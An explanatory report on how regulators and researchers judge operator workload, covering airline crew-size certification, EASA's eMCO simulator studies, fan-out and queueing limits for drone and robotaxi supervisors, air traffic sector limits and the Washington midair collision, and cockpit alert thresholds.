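The FAA makes its final decision on crew size only after experienced pilots trained on the aircraft have flown it. It strongly recommends including airline pilots who routinely fly similar aircraft, as well as test pilots from the manufacturer and the FAA. The flights should cover a representative mix of airports and approaches, bad weather, dense traffic, missed approaches and diversions. The test crew should also work a realistic schedule, including night departures, the longest permitted duty periods and the shortest permitted rests. Airlines may legally depart with certain equipment out of order, so some test flights should begin with such equipment not working and then simulate a further failure.

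One of those failures is the loss of a pilot. Where the operating rules require two pilots, the manufacturer has to show that one can fly the aircraft and land it safely if the other becomes totally incapacitated at any point in the flight. The FAA supports this requirement with American accident data from January 1980 to July 1989. In all 51 incapacitations recorded on airline flights, the other pilot recovered the aircraft normally. The 32 cases in charter and similar commercial flying led to 32 deaths, and the 262 cases in private and other general flying led to 180, all attributed to single-pilot operation. The data leave out hours flown, so they cannot be used to compare rates, but they do show that an airline crew can recover from the loss of one pilot.

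### Judgement instead of a limit

Observers on the test flights record errors, missed radio calls and trouble with checklists or the flight management system. The pilots fill in workload questionnaires, and the team may interview them afterwards. The evaluators then roughly rank the new aircraft on each Appendix D factor against the reference aircraft, or against their impression of a typical modern one. Higher workload does not automatically fail the new aircraft, but the team has to understand and resolve the reasons for it. The aircraft passes when the team agrees that suitably trained pilots can manage all the workload elements in the appendix. The FAA wrote in 1993 that the state of the art relied on "structured subjective evaluations", even when a manufacturer supplied numerical data.

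The FAA's reason is that pilots differ, test conditions vary and the criteria are hard to measure precisely. Another reason is that there is no agreed workload score above which people fail. Observers can also give weight to an event that an average would hide, such as one radio call that both pilots missed. A numerical limit might encourage a manufacturer to meet it by moving work into whatever the test did not count.

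Relying on judgement has drawbacks, however. An outsider cannot easily check a consensus, and another team might reach a different one. The manufacturer prepares the plan for collecting and analysing the data, although the FAA must ensure the measures are valid and encourages consultation with outside specialists. Test pilots also know that they are being watched and that failures are likely, which probably keeps them more alert than an ordinary crew on an uneventful flight. Comparison with a proven cockpit helps least when the proposal is to remove one of the pilots.

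### The proposal to rest one pilot during cruise

Aircraft manufacturers have proposed extended minimum-crew operations (eMCO) for long flights, in which one pilot stays at the controls during cruise while the other sleeps, and both are on duty for the busier phases. Very long flights now carry extra pilots so that the crew can take turns resting. The manufacturers want to reduce the number of pilots needed on such flights, and new equipment would make up for the sleeping pilot's absence.

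EASA commissioned a study from the Dutch and German national aerospace centres to find out whether having one pilot fly while the other rests could be as safe as having two pilots on duty. *Final report on risk assessment for eMCOs and SiPOs* (Zon and Roelen, 2025) describes the plan they assessed. Before one pilot leaves, the autopilot must be on, the aircraft must have no serious failure, and the crew must not expect any weather or airspace problem that would need both pilots. After a briefing, the resting pilot is away for up to two and a half hours. If something goes wrong or the work becomes too much, the pilot flying wakes the other.

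Manufacturers argue that modern aircraft already perform most tasks in cruise and can tolerate more failures than older ones. Short periods with one pilot awake are not new either, since European guidance allows a pilot to nap in the seat for up to 45 minutes while the other flies. *Report on the preliminary safety risk identification for SiPOs* (Roelen and van Droogenbroeck, 2025) lists the aims that Airbus gave for its design in 2022, which include managing drowsiness and incapacitation, simplifying the cockpit, giving more help with system failures, reducing the risk of error and allowing a safe lavatory break. The manufacturers did not tell the researchers how the equipment would achieve these aims.

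### Alone at the controls of an A320

Fischer, Buch and Niedermeier (2025), in *Ancillary Report on Task 4 “Duration of sleep inertia” and Task 6*, tested the idea in an Airbus A320 simulator in Braunschweig. They wanted to know how the pilot flying would cope alone, and how the other pilot would perform with sleep inertia, the grogginess and impaired thinking that follow waking. Ten pilots, in five crews of two, arrived at 3 a.m. after about three and a half hours' sleep and began the simulated flight at 6 a.m. Half an hour later, the first officer put on a sleeping mask and tried to sleep in the cockpit seat.

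Two crews completed the planned 150 minutes. Their captains rated themselves every half hour, and the averages were as follows.

| Minutes into the simulation | Situation | Workload (1–5) | Sleepiness (1–9) | Boredom (1–7) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Both pilots on duty | 2.5 | 5.0 | 2.5 |
| 30 | First officer begins rest | 2.5 | 5.0 | 4.5 |
| 60 | Captain alone | 1.5 | 8.0 | 5.5 |
| 90 | Captain alone | 2.0 | 8.0 | 5.0 |
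| 120 | Captain alone | 1.0 | 8.5 | 6.0 |
| 150 | Captain alone | 2.5 | 5.5 | 3.0 |
| 180 | First officer back on duty | 2.0 | 7.0 | 5.5 |
| 210 | Both pilots on duty | 2.0 | 4.0 | 3.5 |
| End | After an engine fire | 3.5 | 5.0 | 2.0 |

After an hour and a half alone, both captains gave workload the lowest possible rating and scored near the top of the sleepiness scale. An evaluator looking only for excessive workload would have passed this part of the flight. Fischer and colleagues write in their conclusion that workload rose while the captain was alone, but their tables and summary show it was lower.

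Four of the five captains reported high fatigue at some point while alone, and several pilots believed they had briefly fallen asleep. The early start explains some of this fatigue. The captains also had no coffee or food, which they normally use to stay awake, and some kept still or made fewer calls to avoid waking their colleague. No crew flew the same route with both pilots on duty throughout, so the experiment doesn't show how much of the fatigue came from being alone and how much came from a short night and a long watch.

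For the other three crews, a controller announced after 67 minutes that the destination airport had closed. The captain had to wake the first officer, and three minutes after the announcement an engine caught fire. The two crews who had completed their rest period faced the same events later, when the first officer had been awake for about an hour. The crews with a newly woken first officer were hardly slower at the urgent steps, taking an average of 1.0 minute to press the fire button, against 0.9 for the others, and 2.0 minutes to release the second extinguisher, against 1.8. They took much longer to clear the warning, 6.1 minutes against 2.3, but that step is not urgent and one crew accounted for most of the gap.

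One of the three newly woken first officers did not consider himself fit to act, so his captain did both jobs and cross-checked his own actions as best he could. The captain succeeded but reported that it took more effort. The study was also a mild test of sleep inertia. The researchers managed to record the sleep of only two of the woken pilots, who had slept for about 38 minutes and woke from light sleep, in the morning, nearly four minutes before the fire. Waking from deep sleep in the middle of the night would probably be worse. Sleep inertia also tends to harm accuracy more than speed, and Fischer and colleagues mainly measured speed.

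The newly woken crews said it was hard to work as a team again, partly because one pilot had been out of the loop for so long. One captain slowed his work to give his colleague time to wake up. Captains were also reluctant to end the rest period, although they quickly recognised the airport closure as a reason to do so.

### Illness and hydraulic failure in an A350

Nine other crews flew an Airbus A350 simulator in Munich in September 2024. Niedermeier and Buch (2025), in *Nominal and Failure Condition Simulator Studies*, gave each crew two problems, and this time the captain rested. The captains waited awake in a briefing room or a coffee bar. To imitate recovery from sleep inertia, the procedure barred them from acting or joining in decisions until 15 minutes after they were recalled.

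In the first scenario, a passenger fell ill over the Atlantic. The cabin crew reported that he was dizzy, then unconscious, then better, and finally in a critical condition. The weather at Lisbon, the most obvious place to land, worsened until the airport closed. The pilot flying had to decide when to call the captain back. Three of the nine pilots did so when a diversion was merely possible. The other six waited until they thought one was necessary, and five of those had been alone for more than 35 minutes by then.

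The median rating of mental demand before the captain resumed duty was only 3 on a scale from 0 to 10, although individual ratings varied widely. Pilots who recalled the captain early reported lower workload than those who waited. This is consistent with the hardest part being handling several developments alone, but nine crews provide only weak evidence. The result still suggests that the pilot flying should be allowed to call for help before being sure of needing it.

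In one crew, the pilot flying chose Lisbon without noticing that it had closed. The crew corrected the mistake after the captain returned and they worked through the decision together. In another crew, the captain was already back in his seat when he first chose Lisbon, also without noticing that it had closed, and that crew eventually picked Rabat. A senior pilot with a colleague present can evidently make the same error as a junior pilot alone, but when there are two pilots, one may catch the other's error.

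Five of the nine captains entered data or helped choose an airport before their 15-minute wait was over. They had not actually slept, so they had less reason to hold back than a captain who had just woken up. But several pilots considered a fixed waiting period unrealistic, especially for a captain who is responsible for the aircraft.

The second scenario began with an overheating hydraulic system, which the procedure listed as a reason to recall the captain. A second hydraulic system failed as he came back, so the pilot flying worked through two sets of checklist actions while the captain watched. According to Zon and Roelen, workload could become high and differed greatly between crews. The pilots considered a working autopilot essential for anyone completing all the actions alone. Almost all were concerned about having nobody to monitor and cross-check their work.

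### The conclusion on equivalent safety

Zon and Roelen combined these results with interviews, a survey and published research, and considered what might happen in cruise, from a change of route to a fire. They concluded that nobody could currently demonstrate that eMCO is as safe as having two pilots on duty. This is a weaker claim than saying that eMCO is dangerous. Its supporters have to supply the evidence because the proposal must be as safe as present practice.

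Their greatest concerns were incapacitation, cross-checking and sleep inertia. In a simulator study from 1971, pilots took an average of a minute and a half to notice that a colleague was subtly incapacitated. Zon and Roelen found no equipment that could detect the same range of signs as a colleague, from closing eyes to illogical inputs. Software that detects odd inputs is of little use in cruise, when a healthy pilot may make no inputs for a long time. Cabin crew could look in every 15 minutes, but that may be too late, and cargo flights usually have no cabin crew.

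The researchers also found no technology or procedure that could replace all cross-checking. An aircraft system might check predictable tasks, but the lone pilot would have to check the rest, and people often miss their own mistakes.

Sleep inertia can last up to 35 minutes, and the pilot flying has a heavier workload until the other pilot recovers. Some emergencies leave no time for recovery. After a sudden loss of cabin pressure at 35,000 feet, people can typically act usefully for 15 to 30 seconds, and a sleeping pilot would have to wake up, understand the danger and put on a mask within that time. The pilot flying also cannot leave the seat while the other sleeps, and healthy pilots go a little over two hours on average between toilet breaks. If the pilot flying urgently needed the toilet, the only pilot left in the cockpit could be one who was barely awake.

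The evidence behind this conclusion is thin in places. The two experiments together had 28 participants, too few to estimate how often things would go wrong. Fischer and colleagues had planned for ten crews, each flying twice, but recruited only five in ten months. They offered no pay beyond expenses, and the subject was politically sensitive among pilots, so those who took part may not be typical. Decisions on crew size are usually based on comparison with a proven arrangement, but neither experiment had a group that flew the whole scenario with two pilots on duty.

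The researchers could not test the manufacturers' claims for their new equipment either, because they did not have the details. A better failure display or a reliable drowsiness detector might change the result. Zon and Roelen did not expect savings for airlines unless the authorities also lengthened the permitted duty hours, and they found no sign that anyone planned this.

The sensitivity of the subject affected how the study reached the public. Ferraiuolo (2025) records in *Final report on stakeholder engagement* that the researchers consulted Airbus, Dassault, Embraer, and the European and international pilots' associations. The researchers stopped updating their website in September 2023 at EASA's request, and they did not present the work at outside conferences. However, EASA made the reports available for download.

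The reports inform EASA's rulemaking task on eMCO (RMT.0739) but don't bind the agency, and the views in them are the researchers' own. When the final reports came out in June 2025, European rules still required two pilots for commercial flights on any jet, or on any aircraft with more than nine passenger seats, with exceptions only for certain turboprops.

### One pilot for the whole flight

Single-pilot operations would go further and leave the second pilot on the ground. Roelen and van Droogenbroeck assessed this from published research and existing practice, without running experiments. Authorities have already certified some small jets for one pilot, including the HondaJet, on condition that equipment such as the autopilot works and that nobody significantly changes the cockpit layout. Europe's certification standard for large aircraft has a section 25.1523 similar to the American one.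 If EASA lifted the separate requirement for two pilots, a manufacturer would have to show that one person could manage all six workload functions in every phase of flight. Roelen and van Droogenbroeck reject simply applying the small-aircraft rules to large aircraft, because those rules accept a lower level of safety and a crash of a large airliner could kill ten to a hundred times as many people.

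Pilots' unions have campaigned against flying with one pilot. The Air Line Pilots Association, a North American union, called its 2019 paper *The Dangers of Single-Pilot Operations*. Pilots who answered the study's survey expected loneliness, boredom and fatigue in cruise, and too much work for one person during take-off, landing and emergencies. In the A320 experiment, pilots added that junior colleagues would have less chance to learn by working beside experienced ones. Unions have an interest in protecting jobs, as manufacturers do in selling aircraft, but the experiments support some of these concerns, particularly those about boredom and fatigue.

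Incapacitation is the hardest problem, because there is no resting pilot on board to take over. The aircraft would have to detect the pilot's condition, almost immediately if it is close to the ground, then choose an airport, fly there and land. If an aircraft could do all that, its pilot would mostly monitor it and occasionally have to make difficult decisions at unpredictable moments. Roelen and van Droogenbroeck note that researchers do not yet fully understand how such sudden increases in workload affect decisions. Bainbridge described the same difficulty in process plants.

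A trained flight attendant or off-duty pilot could serve as a backup, but the airline would have to carry one on every flight and keep them proficient. A pilot on the ground could also serve, but assigning one to each flight would save no labour and would make communication harder. To save labour, one ground operator could watch several flights and give full attention to any that needs help. That operator would need a secure and reliable data link, and would face the same long quiet periods and sudden demands as the pilot in the air. If two flights needed help at once, one would have to wait or go to another operator.

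## Deciding how many machines one person can supervise

An operator on the ground can look after more aircraft if each one rarely needs help and the help is quick. In *Metrics for Evaluating Human-Robot Interactions*, Olsen and Goodrich, two computer scientists at Brigham Young University, turned this into a way to estimate fan-out, the number of machines one person can supervise at once. They started from a robot's neglect time, which is how long it can work acceptably without attention. Interaction time is how long a person then has to spend getting it working well again.

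Suppose a delivery drone flies for 9 minutes by itself and then needs 1 minute of instruction. It takes up 1 minute in every 10, or a tenth of the operator's time. While it flies by itself, the operator has 9 minutes free, enough to instruct nine other drones if they need help one after another. The operator can therefore supervise ten:

fan-out = (neglect time ÷ interaction time) + 1 = (9 ÷ 1) + 1 = 10

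The extra 1 is the drone the operator is dealing with at the time. A designer can raise fan-out by making the drone more independent or the controls quicker to use. Doubling the neglect time to 18 minutes gives a fan-out of 19, and so does halving the interaction time to 30 seconds.

Interaction time is hard to measure directly because the operator may spend a while thinking before touching the controls. In *Fan-out*, Olsen and Wood instead measured how many robots people could keep going and how long each robot stayed active, then calculated the interaction time from those figures. If each robot stays active for 10 minutes and people can manage only four, each robot takes 2.5 minutes of attention, even if the operator's hands are on the controls for only one minute.

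### Adding the time that machines wait

A drone that needs help may not get it at once. Cummings and Mitchell (2008), in *Predicting Controller Capacity in Remote Supervision of Multiple Unmanned Vehicles*, added this waiting time to the interaction time. If each drone in the example waits 1 minute, the estimate falls by almost half:

fan-out = 9 ÷ (1 + 1) + 1 = 5.5

In practice, that means five drones. *Predicting Controller Capacity in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAV's*, a set of lecture slides on the work by Corbin, Kunzi and Yue (2009), lists three reasons a drone may have to wait for the operator. The operator may be working out a solution, busy with another drone, or slow to respond to a new situation after losing situation awareness.

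In the formula with waiting time, Cummings and Mitchell count a drone's wait as if it used up the operator's time, although the operator is busy with a different drone. If only the operator's time counted, a 1-minute wait would lengthen each drone's cycle to 11 minutes, and one person could supervise eleven drones, though all of them would perform worse. Counting the wait makes sense when a waiting drone is burning fuel or heading for danger, but it makes the estimate too low for a machine that can park safely.

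In a simulation of several identical, independent drones, Cummings and Mitchell found that including waiting time cut the predicted fan-out by up to 67%, mostly because operators had lost situation awareness. Under management by exception, in which the automation acts unless the operator objects, the prediction still fell by 36%. Reductions of that size would lower a fan-out of ten to between three and six.

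### Utilisation and queues

A fan-out of ten keeps the operator busy every minute and works only if the drones need help one after another, with no overlap. Real requests bunch together, so planners look at utilisation, the share of time the operator is busy, and use queueing theory to estimate how long requests will wait.

In the simplest queue, requests arrive at random, take varying lengths of time, and get attention in order of arrival. The average wait before the operator starts a request, measured in average task lengths, is utilisation ÷ (1 − utilisation), where utilisation is the share of time the operator is busy. The wait is one task length at 50% utilisation, about 2.3 at 70%, and 9 at 90%. If tasks average two minutes, going from 70% to 90% lengthens the average wait from under 5 minutes to 18. If every task takes the same time, the waits are half as long but rise in the same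 proportion.

The drones in the example form a slightly different queue, because a drone that is already waiting cannot make another request. The table shows the result of a standard calculation for such a fleet, with neglect times that vary randomly around an average of 9 minutes and interaction times that vary randomly around an average of 1 minute.

| Drones | Operator busy | Average wait (minutes) | Time with three or more drones needing help at once |
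|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 48% | 0.5 | 5% |
| 8 | 71% | 1.3 | 25% |
| 10 | 83% | 2.0 | 46% |

With ten drones the operator now has some idle time, but for nearly half the shift at least two drones are waiting while the operator helps another. Cutting the fleet by a fifth, to eight drones, shortens the average wait by more than a third.

### Where the 70% limit comes from

Researchers often recommend keeping utilisation below about 70%. In the main experiment behind the figure, published in 2007, Mary Cummings and Stephanie Guerlain had 42 US Navy personnel supervise 8, 12 or 16 simulated missiles in flight, redirecting them to urgent targets while handling secondary tasks. People supervising 16 missiles did significantly worse on three measures of performance and had poorer situation awareness. Cummings and Guerlain concluded that 70% utilisation was a valid threshold for predicting a serious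 decline, and compared their result with studies in which air traffic controllers did worse with 17 aircraft than with 10 or 11. Researchers also cite a 1978 paper in which David Schmidt analysed the controller's workload as a queue.

This is enough to support a rule of thumb. An experiment with three fleet sizes can show that people cope better with 12 missiles than with 16, but not exactly where performance starts to fall. In the queue calculation, waits grow increasingly fast as utilisation rises, with no sudden change at 70%, so the acceptable utilisation depends on how much harm a wait does.

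The right utilisation limit also depends on how long tasks take. At 70% utilisation, a request waits about 23 seconds on average if tasks take 10 seconds, but nearly 12 minutes if they take 5 minutes. An air traffic controller might accept a 23-second wait, but a 12-minute wait would be unacceptable for two aircraft on a collision course. Utilisation figures also tend to leave out silent monitoring, as time-line analysis does, so an operator who is 70% busy may have much less than 30% of their attention to spare. A team that adopts the limit should test it with its own operators and tasks.

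### Drone operators in practice

Early simulator studies suggested that even a second drone was difficult to manage without automation. In 2005, Stephen Dixon, Christopher Wickens and Dervon Chang reported a study in which 36 licensed pilots flew simulated military missions with one drone and with two. The pilots had to complete the route, search for targets and watch for system faults. Some had an autopilot, some had audible alerts, and some had neither. Both aids reduced interference between tasks, and the autopilot also improved the search for targets. Pilots who had to steer each drone by hand had little neglect time, the time a drone can be left unattended.

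Today's delivery drones are far more independent. Julie Adams of Oregon State University and colleagues worked with Wing, a drone delivery company, on an evaluation for an FAA research programme. According to Aptima's *m:N Working Group Meeting Summary* (2025), from a meeting at NASA's Langley Research Center, each pilot in command was responsible for drones flying from 10 to 24 "nests", the sites they operate from. During the trials, the pilots had to keep drones clear of other aircraft by hand, sometimes handling two conflicts at once, and deal with changes in the weather.

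Adams's team found no major difference in workload or situation awareness across that range of nests, although pilots with more nests interacted with the system more often. Workload stayed low to moderate, and a single conflict raised it moderately regardless of the number of drones. During double conflicts, pilots had the lowest overall workload but poorer situation awareness.

Adams concluded that communication requirements affected performance and workload more than the number of drones did. In a related paper, *Workload Modeling for 1:N UAS Delivery Operations*, Mallampati, Bhagat Smith and colleagues (2025) question the common belief that the ratio of people to drones determines workload when the drones are highly autonomous. This fits the fan-out formula, in which a drone that almost never needs help adds almost nothing to the operator's work. However, finding no major difference does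 not prove that none exists, and these results come from one company's aircraft and controls. They also provide little evidence about workload when many drones need help at once.

NASA is working on interfaces for much larger fleets, including one that its Human-Autonomy Teaming Laboratory designed for a person responsible for 100 small drones. The interface has a map of the drones' positions and routes in the middle and lists of aircraft, tasks and alerts at the sides. *HAT m:N Cognitive Task Analysis (CTA)* examines how well the interface supports that job. The figure of 100 is the fleet size NASA designed for, not a proven limit on how many drones one person can supervise.

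Another approach is to have several people share a fleet. *Operator Workload and Task Allocation in m:N Operational Architectures*, a NASA-hosted study, recruited 10 experienced drone operators for simulated package delivery to examine how workload, trust and self-confidence affect the way they allocate tasks. NASA plans for operators at Langley to hand over any "unhealthy" aircraft so that one person can concentrate on it.

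Operators can shorten waits by sharing requests. *Shared UAV enterprise operator pooling framework (SUAVE)* (Bush, 2015) analysed fan-out for a pool of operators as a queueing problem. In the simple queue described earlier, if two operators work separately and are each busy 70% of the time, requests wait an average of 2.3 task lengths. If they share one list of requests, the average wait falls to just under one task length, and with ten operators it falls to less than a tenth of one. The calculation leaves out the time an operator needs to understand a drone that someone else has been watching, which could cancel much of the benefit when a fault is complicated.

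### The FAA's Part 108 proposal

In the United States, section 107.35 of Title 14 allows a person to operate only one small drone at a time. Rupprecht Law's *Section 107.35 Operation of multiple small unmanned aircraft* explains that an operator needs an FAA waiver to fly more than one at once.

On 7 August 2025, the FAA proposed Part 108, a set of rules for routine drone flights beyond the operator's sight. Companies would appoint an operations supervisor, responsible for overall safety, and flight coordinators, who would directly oversee the aircraft. The proposal does not set a fixed number of drones per coordinator. According to a lawyer's summary, *The BVLOS Rulemaking* (Nilsson, 2025), a company could not assign a coordinator more aircraft than they could safely manage in normal and emergency conditions.

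According to the law firm Pillsbury, the proposal would limit companies with a permit, the simpler of two kinds of approval, to 100 drones for deliveries and 25 for some other uses. Riskier or larger operations would need a certificate and a closer FAA review. These caps do not limit how many drones each person supervises, because a company with 100 drones might employ two coordinators or twenty.

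Like the rule on airline crews, the proposal leaves the number of people to judgement. Avoiding a single ratio makes sense because one drone might need help every few minutes and another once a week. The requirement to consider emergencies is stricter than a limit on average workload would be, but its effect will depend on the evidence the FAA accepts. If a company only has to demonstrate one failure at a time, it could justify far more drones per person than if it has to demonstrate a loss of communications across the fleet.

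The FAA sent its final version of the rule to the White House's regulatory review office on 10 July 2026 without publishing the text (Harrison, 2026, *Part 108 final rule sent to OIRA for review*). It was still there on 3 December, four days before the legal deadline to issue it (Ryan, 2026, *FAA Approaches December Deadline for Part 108 Rule*). The FAA had reopened public comments in January, but only on right of way and equipment that makes aircraft visible to each other electronically. The final wording on flight coordinators could therefore differ from the proposal.

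### Limits on air traffic sectors

Air traffic control has had to quantify this problem for decades. Controllers away from airports each work a sector, a block of airspace with its own radio frequency. In the United States, the FAA sets an alert value for each sector, starting from how long an aircraft usually takes to cross it. The standard value is 10 aircraft for an average crossing of 6 minutes, 17 for 10 minutes, and at most 18. These figures correspond to about 36 seconds of work per aircraft. For a 10-minute crossing, 600 seconds ÷ 36 is 16.7, so the calculation is much like the one for fan-out.

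Traffic can exceed this value, but when it is forecast to do so, managers consider whether to delay flights, reroute them or divide the sector between two controllers. Local staff can also adjust the value, because 15 aircraft flying level in parallel need less attention than 8 that are climbing and descending across each other's paths.

EUROCONTROL, the European air traffic organisation, uses simulation to estimate capacity. Analysts run a day's traffic through a sector, add up the time for each controller task, and treat the controller as overloaded when the total passes 42 minutes in an hour, or 70% utilisation. The remaining 18 minutes allow for work the model leaves out and for short recovery periods.

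The German Aerospace Center (DLR) has tried to raise the limit by giving the controller an AI partner, the Digital Interactive Reliable Controller. It carries out some tasks by itself and agrees with the human controller on who does what. In simulations, these human-AI pairs handled up to 25% more traffic than the sector's defined maximum, according to Military & Aerospace Electronics' *DLR studies human-AI collaboration for future flight operations*.

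The result comes from DLR itself, and "up to" describes the best case. If the digital partner fails while the pair is handling 20 aircraft in a sector where the limit for one person is 16, the human controller must handle all 20 alone, four more than that limit. A safe limit for the pair therefore depends partly on how quickly managers can reduce the traffic or find a second controller.

### Combined positions in the Washington collision

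A control tower can change how many aircraft each controller handles during a shift by combining or separating two positions. On 29 January 2025, one controller at Ronald Reagan Washington National Airport was working both local control, which handles aeroplanes taking off and landing, and helicopter control. At about 8:48 p.m., an Army helicopter and a regional jet collided half a mile from the airport, killing all 67 people on board.

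Homendy (2026) gave Congress the full analysis from the National Transportation Safety Board's investigation in *On The NTSB Final Report on the DCA Midair Collision*. In the 20 minutes before the collision, the controller was responsible for 7 to 12 aircraft at a time. He told investigators that he felt "a little overwhelmed" 10 to 15 minutes before the collision, when he had five helicopters and five aeroplanes. He thought about asking for a separate helicopter controller, but then a helicopter left the area and the work seemed manageable. He said he would have asked if two more had arrived.

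The traffic built up again. About 90 seconds before the collision, the controller had 12 aircraft on frequency. In the final two minutes, he and the pilots made 29 radio transmissions, about one every four seconds. He communicated with only six of the aircraft in that time but still had to keep track of the other six. He had meant to warn the jet's crew about the helicopter, but other tasks kept him from getting back to them.

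Investigators judged that the controller had probably become overwhelmed again. When he noticed how close the two aircraft were, he asked the helicopter crew whether they could see the jet and told them to pass behind it. The crew did not receive part of that instruction. Standard procedure was to issue a safety alert with the other aircraft's position and an instruction to turn, climb or descend, which takes more thought to compose. According to the analysis, a proper alert to either crew could have let them avoid the collision.

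The tower had enough staff to separate the combined positions, and Homendy's account includes the finding that the supervisor should have done so. One controller would then have handled the 7 aeroplanes and another the 5 helicopters, instead of one handling all 12 aircraft. The investigators reasonably thought that a separate helicopter controller might have spotted the conflict earlier. Some controllers at the airport preferred to combine the positions because it spared them coordinating with a colleague.

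The supervisor had to choose when to separate the combined positions, based on factors such as traffic, weather and staffing. He later said this had not been necessary in the previous hour because there was only one helicopter at a time, but that does not match the recorded traffic. Helicopter control had been separate for less than an hour and a half that day and combined for more than five hours before the accident, according to a board presentation by the NTSB (2026). Staff did not have to log when they combined the positions, so managers could not easily see how often this happened at busy times.

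The NTSB listed the high workload of the combined positions among the causes of the collision, along with the lack of a process for assessing risk as conditions changed. Other causes included a helicopter route that ran too close to the approach path and heavy reliance on pilots to see and avoid each other. Planning for typical traffic was not enough, because a manageable load could become excessive within minutes. A tower could set a number of aircraft at which the supervisor must separate the positions, so that a busy controller does not have to recognise the overload and ask for help.

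### Remote assistance for robotaxis

Robotaxi companies also employ people to help many vehicles at once. When a car encounters a confusing situation, such as a blocked lane, these assistants may approve a plan or clarify what the car should do. They do not usually steer, and the automated system remains responsible for the driving. Senator Markey's office (2026) sent questions about this work to seven American companies: Aurora, May Mobility, Motional, Nuro, Tesla, Waymo and Zoox. Axios' *Senator calls for federal oversight of remote helpers for autonomous vehicles* (2026) reported that Markey later accused the industry of "a stunning lack of transparency".

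Waymo (2026) reported that, as of 17 February, it had about 70 remote assistance agents on duty worldwide at any given time and a fleet of 3,000 vehicles, or about 43 vehicles per agent. Not every car is on the road at once, so the number of active cars per agent is lower, at least at quiet times. The fleet was driving over four million miles and providing over 400,000 rides a week. Those rides average about 34 an hour for each agent on duty.

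A ratio of 43 cars to one agent could be cautious or reckless, depending on how often the cars need help and how long each request takes to handle. If all 3,000 cars were running and each needed one minute of help every two hours, an average of 25 of the 70 agents would be busy. The queue calculation would predict almost no waiting, and a manager might conclude that the company had too many agents.

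That prediction holds only if the cars need help independently of each other. A power cut, a flood, a faulty software update or a lost data connection can stop many cars in the same minute. If 300 cars need help at once, the 70 agents can answer only 70 at a time, so the last cars wait about four minutes even if each answer takes one minute. If the situation is unfamiliar and each answer takes three minutes, the last cars wait about twelve minutes, yet the average for the month would hardly change. Sharing requests among all the agents does not solve this, because the same event keeps them all busy.

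On 20 December 2025, a power cut put out traffic lights across much of San Francisco. Waymo's cars can treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, and the company said they crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. But some cars sent requests for a person to confirm that it was safe to go, and the requests arrived faster than staff could answer them. The company acknowledged that the backlog delayed some cars and added to the congestion.

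A company can prepare for such a surge by keeping agents on call, having cars pull over safely while they wait, or changing the software so that cars no longer request help with dark signals. To judge whether those measures are enough, a regulator would need to know the largest number of cars that requested help at once and how long the last of them waited.

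## Designing alerts for an operator under load

A single aircraft can also produce a surge of alerts, because one broken part may trigger them in every system that depends on it. The American rule on cockpit alerts for large aircraft is section 25.1322 of Title 14. The FAA's *14 CFR 25.1322 amendment 131* (2022) gives the current text, which took effect in January 2011. The FAA replaced the 1977 version, which prescribed separate coloured lights, because newer systems that combine text, sound and vibration were better at alerting a crew and helping them decide what to do. Section 25.1302 covers cockpit equipment more generally.

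### Warnings, cautions and advisories

The rule sorts alerts by how soon the crew must know about a problem and how soon they must act on it.

| Level | Crew must be aware | Crew must respond | Colour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warning | Immediately | Immediately | Red |
| Caution | Immediately | Afterwards | Amber or yellow |
| Advisory | Yes, but not at once | Possibly, afterwards | Any except red or green |

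An engine fire calls for a warning. A failed hydraulic pump would usually call for a caution if another pump is still working, because the crew can finish a turn before dealing with it. Warnings and cautions must attract attention through at least two senses, so that a pilot who is looking out of the window can still hear or feel the alert. An advisory need only appear on a display the crew check from time to time.

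Every alert has to give the crew enough information to identify the problem and decide what to do. It must also be easy to detect and understand in all foreseeable conditions, including when several alerts appear together.

The matching advisory circular, the FAA's *Flightcrew Alerting* (2010), recommends a distinct voice message or tone for the most urgent warnings, such as those about nearby terrain, so that pilots know what is wrong without looking at another display. A spoken message should not begin with "don't", because a pilott who misses that word will hear the opposite instruction.

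When several alerts occur at once, time-critical warnings normally come first, followed by other warnings, cautions and advisories. The crew should hear one alert at a time, so each sound normally finishes before the next begins. But a more urgent alert must interrupt if waiting would delay the crew's response. On a screen, the designer can put the newest or most urgent message at the top of its category. The order may also need to change with the phase of flight, since a terrain warning matters more near a mountain.

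Manufacturers must also limit unnecessary alerts. The FAA calls an alert false when a failure of the sensor or alerting system causes it, and a nuisance alert when the system is working as designed but the alert is inappropriate or unnecessary. Neither calls for action, so both are a nuisance to a busy pilot. The FAA warns that frequent false or nuisance alerts add to the crew's workload, reduce their confidence in the system and may lead them to ignore a real alert.

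If a faulty alert makes it hard to fly safely, the crew must have a way to silence it. They must not be able to do this by accident or habit, and the cockpit must clearly show that the alert is off. Pulling a circuit breaker is not an acceptable primary method. In 1987 a Northwest Airlines jet crashed on take-off from Detroit with its flaps and slats retracted, killing 156 people. The warning that should have alerted the crew had no electrical power. Investigators could not establish why, but some pilots habitually pulled its circuit breaker to stop nuisance alerts while taxiing.

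### Choosing an alert threshold

Signal detection theory explains why designers cannot simply remove unnecessary alerts. Sensor readings vary even when nothing is wrong, so some safe situations look much like dangerous ones. The system gives an alert whenever a reading passes a threshold the designer has chosen. Raising the threshold reduces false alarms but causes the system to miss more hazards. To reduce both, the designer needs a better sensor or more information.

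The rarity of real hazards makes the problem worse. Suppose that 1 event in 1,000 is hazardous, and that a system detects 95% of hazards but also gives a false alarm for 5% of safe events. Among 100,000 events there are 100 hazards and 99,900 safe events. The system gives 95 correct alerts and 4,995 false alarms, so the share of alerts that are real is:

95 ÷ (95 + 4,995) = 1.9%

Only about 1 alert in 54 is real. An operator who dismissed every alert would be right 98% of the time but would miss every hazard the system caught. If the designer switched the same system on only in conditions where 1 event in 10 is hazardous, 68% of its alerts would be real. Restricting an alert to the phases of flight where it matters can therefore greatly increase the share of alerts that are real.

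The table shows the effect of raising the threshold while the sensor and the hazard rate stay the same. It assumes that readings from safe and hazardous events follow bell curves of equal width.

| False alarms among safe events | Hazards detected | Alerts that are real | Best choice if a miss costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 95% | 2% | 1,000 times as much as a false alarm |
| 1% | 83% | 8% | About 100 times as much |
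| 0.1% | 58% | 37% | About 9 times as much |

The last column comes from a standard result in the theory. The system should give an alert when a reading is more typical of a hazard than of a safe event by at least this ratio:

(odds against a hazard) × (cost of a false alarm ÷ cost of a miss)

In the first row, the odds are 999 to 1 and a miss is 1,000 times as bad as a false alarm, so the ratio is about 1. The system should therefore alert the operator whenever a reading looks even slightly more like a hazard than a safe event. A missed hazard in flight can kill hundreds of people, while a false alarm may take a few seconds to deal with, so designers have good reason to accept many false alarms.

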